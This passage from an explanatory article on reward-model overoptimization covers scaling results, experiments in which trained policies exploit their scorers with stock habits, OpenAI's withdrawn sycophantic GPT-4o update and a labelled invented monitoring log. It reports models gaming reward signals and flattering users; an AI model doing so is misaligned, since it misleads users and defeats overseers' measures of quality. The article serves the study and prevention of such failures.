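| 30,000 | A pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

The right answer appeared by N = 10 but was replaced by N = 30. In the last row, the reference reward also ranks the pothole above the sponge, which shows a weakness of the experiment. A reference reward makes errors, and scorers trained on its labels can learn them. The measured curves don't include harm from these shared errors.

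### What later experiments changed

The curve that fits reinforcement learning results also fits methods such as DPO that train no separate scorer. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted it to win rates judged by GPT-4, with half the error of a quadratic curve. Adding a length correction to the training objective did not prevent win rates from declining and may have made the decline worse.

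Gao and colleagues found no simple formula for the effect of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derived one. If true quality is normally distributed with standard deviation σ, the gain from M comparisons and a KL distance of K is at most

$$
\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\;\log(1+2pM)\}}
$$

where p is the share of all possible responses that are relevant to a given prompt. The data can only help a policy choose among responses that appeared in comparisons, and the best of M normal draws grows roughly as the square root of 2 log M. Beyond a KL distance of about log(pM), further optimisation has nothing left to learn from the data. Ten times as many comparisons therefore justify only about 2.3 more units of KL distance, which in best-of-N means ten times as many samples.

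To test this, Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter reference reward model to label between 600 and 300,000 pairs. The best quality each scorer could reach with best-of-N rose in line with the square root of log M (R² between 0.95 and 0.99). Plain log M fitted the smallest scorer about as well, so the evidence for slow growth is stronger than the evidence for its exact form. They did not use human labels or train a policy. Their second method, reweighting sampled responses, only approximates the ideal result of reinforcement learning.

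A peak is also not inevitable. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that the damage depends on whether the scorer overrates the responses that optimisation favours. A very accurate scorer has fewer errors to exploit. In *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), the choice among training rules designed to cope with a faulty scorer mattered little when the scorer agreed with the reference on 95.2% of pairs. Most scorers cannot reach that level of measured accuracy because human labels are noisy.

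Replacing the scalar scorer with a judge and a rubric does not remove the problem. In a medical experiment in *Rubric Dropout* (2026), the reference score on an outside test peaked at 31.2% around step 240. The training reward kept rising to 72%, but by step 600 the policy was worse than at step 240.

### Counselling replies and stories

In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) trained a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model for 200 steps on each of two tasks in which no program can check the answer. In one, the model wrote replies to counselling patients and was rewarded by a scorer trained on psychologists' preferences. In the other, it wrote short stories and was rewarded by the public LitBench scorer. They used a separate benchmark, graded by language models, to estimate real quality.

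When the model was trained with the scorer alone, its score kept rising, while its benchmark result rose and then fell. By the end, about 60% of counselling replies began with "Okay", up from almost none, and nearly every story contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt.

Held-out pairs were unlikely to reveal the first of these habits, starting replies with "Okay". A single reply that starts this way is acceptable, and a psychologist comparing two replies has no reason to mark it down. The problem is using the same opening hundreds of times, which a scorer that rates one response at a time cannot detect. The exploitation persisted even when the policy continued its own conversations and the scorer's input included the policy's earlier replies.

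The remedy that worked was a list of penalties that changed during training. Every five steps, a large language model read 32 recent responses with their scores, looked for a habit that the scorer seemed to reward, and added at most one penalty to the list. A smaller model then checked every response against the list. With h as the number of penalties a response triggered, the reward was

$$
r_\theta(x,y)-0.5\,h(x,y)
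$$

A penalty left the list once no sampled response triggered it. These are the benchmark results:

| Reward | Counselling, best | Counselling, final | Stories, best | Stories, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scorer only | 3.69 | 3.37 | 58.9 | 54.8 |
| Scorer with penalties | 3.92 | 3.80 | 62.1 | 60.5 |

Part of the counselling gain may come from how the benchmark works. The largest improvement was on a scale that penalizes repeated phrases and formulaic structure, which many of the training penalties also targeted. But the other four scales improved too, by 0.19 to 0.35 points. Both policies finished slightly below their best, so the penalties only slowed the decline.

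Baldo and colleagues also tried to repair the counselling scorer. They built about 15,000 pairs in which the rejected reply showed one of the discovered habits, added them to the original set of roughly 30,000 training examples and retrained. Accuracy on the test set went from 78.48% to 78.61%. When they trained a policy on the new scorer, the benchmark result again rose and then fell, and most of the habits the policy exploited were new. They tried only one round of repair, and the new pairs came from the old scorer and a language-model judge, with no new human labels. Still, they could not have told from the test accuracy that either scorer was exploitable.

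### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, and completed the release the next day. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. By Sunday 27 April, the company had decided this behaviour was unacceptable. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

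OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives an early assessment of how this happened. The company trains ChatGPT's models by reinforcement learning with several reward signals, which cover correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answers. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and also changed how the model used memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. The company published no experiment that separates the effects of the changes.

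Before its release, the new model generally did well on the standard test sets, including those for behaviour. In a trial with a small number of users, people seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that its behaviour felt slightly off, but none of them explicitly reported flattery, and no release test measured it. OpenAI chose to release the update based on the positive results, despite the testers' unease.

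The user trial was a weak check for flattery. OpenAI's trials measure thumbs ratings and preferences between answers, and the new reward signal also came from thumbs ratings. If flattery raises those ratings, it raises both the reward and the trial result. OpenAI later added flattery tests to its release process and promised to block releases over behavioural problems even when user trials look good.

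A year later the company traced a less harmful habit to a reward used in training. In *Where the goblins came from* (2026), OpenAI reports that the use of "goblin" in ChatGPT's answers rose by 175% after the release of GPT-5.1. Users who had chosen a "Nerdy" personality received 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of the responses' mentions of "goblin". OpenAI compared training responses to the same task with and without "goblin" or "gremlin", and found that the reward for the Nerdy style gave higher scores to responses with those words in 76.2% of the datasets it examined.

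The habit also spread to responses without the Nerdy personality, where that reward never applied. OpenAI thinks reusing the policy's own responses as training examples reinforced the habit. The company removed the reward and filtered the training data, but GPT-5.5 had already started training, so the company instructed it to avoid mentioning the creatures. The comparison that exposed the cause is easy to run, and developers can repeat it for any word that becomes suspiciously common.

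### Several scorers at once

If scorers make different mistakes, a response that one overrates may get an accurate score from the others. For *Helping or Herding?* (2023), Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues pretrained five language models that differed only in random seed, then fine-tuned each one five times on the same preference pairs. The 25 scorers were almost equally accurate. At the largest model size, they averaged 71.4% on summaries, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. But two scorers from different pretraining runs chose different responses as the best of 16 more than half the time. Each scorer also rated its own choices higher than the others did, and the gap was widest between scorers from different pretraining runs.

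Combining five scorers gave better results than using one, and varying the pretraining seed helped more than varying only the fine-tuning seed. Developers can average the scores or use a more cautious rule, such as subtracting the standard deviation from the average. They first have to shift the scorers' outputs to a common baseline for each prompt, because training on pairs determines only the differences between scores for the same prompt. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), two cautious rules prevented any visible decline in best-of-N performance, while averaging still allowed a decline when 25% of the labels were wrong. With PPO, the cautious rules also needed a small KL penalty.

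Errors that all the scorers share remain. Policies that Eisenstein and colleagues trained on combined scorers still wrote summaries that were too short when the reward was factual accuracy and too long when it was summary quality. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, express the limit as an effective number of scorers. If J scorers have equally large errors with an average correlation of ρ, averaging them reduces the error variance as much as this number of independent scorers would:

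$$
J_{\text{eff}}=\frac{J}{1+(J-1)\rho}
$$

With a correlation of 0.5, five scorers are worth 1.7 independent ones, and no number of them is worth more than two.

Disagreement between scorers can therefore reveal some errors, but not those that all the scorers share. If all five add an undeserved point to any answer with a list, the average for those answers is a point too high, and the scorers disagree no more than before. Afrin and Shihab prove that the scores alone can't distinguish such a shared error from real quality. Detecting it requires an outside measurement, such as human judgements or a program that checks the answer.

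### Monitoring a training run

Developers can find many of these problems before they train anything:

1. Sample 256 responses from the starting policy to each of a few hundred prompts, and use them to simulate best-of-N at N = 4, 16, 64 and 256. Ask people to compare the selected responses with ordinary ones, without telling them which is which. If their preference levels off or falls while the score rises, the scorer needs work.
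2. Read the highest-scoring responses side by side. Repeated openings and stock phrases are easy to miss in single responses.
3. During training, record the score, the KL distance, the average length and the score from a second scorer with different pretraining. Also count how many responses share the same first words.
4. At regular checkpoints, have people label fresh pairs of the current policy's responses, and recompute the scorer's accuracy on them. Have people compare the current policy with the starting one as well.
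5. Before the run begins, decide which result will end it.

A scorer that passes the first step may still fail during reinforcement learning, which changes the policy much more. The invented log below shows what the later steps might produce. Each checkpoint uses 200 new pairs and 400 comparisons against the starting policy.

| Step | KL distance | Score | Second scorer | Words per response | Accuracy on fresh pairs | Wins against starting policy |
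|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 180 | 71% | – |
| 100 | 5 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 195 | 69% | 63% |
| 200 | 20 | 1.7 | 1.1 | 230 | 66% | 68% |
| 300 | 45 | 2.4 | 1.2 | 310 | 60% | 66% |
| 400 | 80 | 3.0 | 1.1 | 420 | 55% | 58% |

The human win rate is the best basis for the stopping rule, because the other figures are only indirect signs of quality. With 400 comparisons per checkpoint, the difference between two checkpoints has a standard error of about 3.4 points. A reasonable rule is to stop when the win rate falls more than 7 points (about two standard errors) below its best value, and return to the best checkpoint. In this run, the win rate falls that far at step 400, so the developers keep the policy from step 200.

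Warning signs already appear at step 300. The second scorer's score has almost stopped rising and responses are a third longer, although the fall in the win rate could be chance. A developer who can't afford human votes at every checkpoint could save them for checkpoints like this one. Accuracy on fresh pairs is harder to interpret because its margin of error is about 7 points and it tends to fall as the policy's responses become more alike. Having two people judge each pair shows whether raters also find the responses harder to tell apart.

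The fresh pairs can also train the next scorer. If reinforcement learning covers a distance d in k equal stages, with a new scorer for each, Gao and colleagues' formula predicts an extra gain of

$$
\beta\,d\,\log k
$$

With β = 0.2 and d = 4.5, two stages would add 0.62 to the earlier gain of 0.90. This assumes that every new scorer is as good for the current policy as the first was for the starting one. In practice the benefit shrinks with each round, according to *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey. Each new scorer also needs its own best-of-N test, because retraining can replace one exploitable flaw with another.
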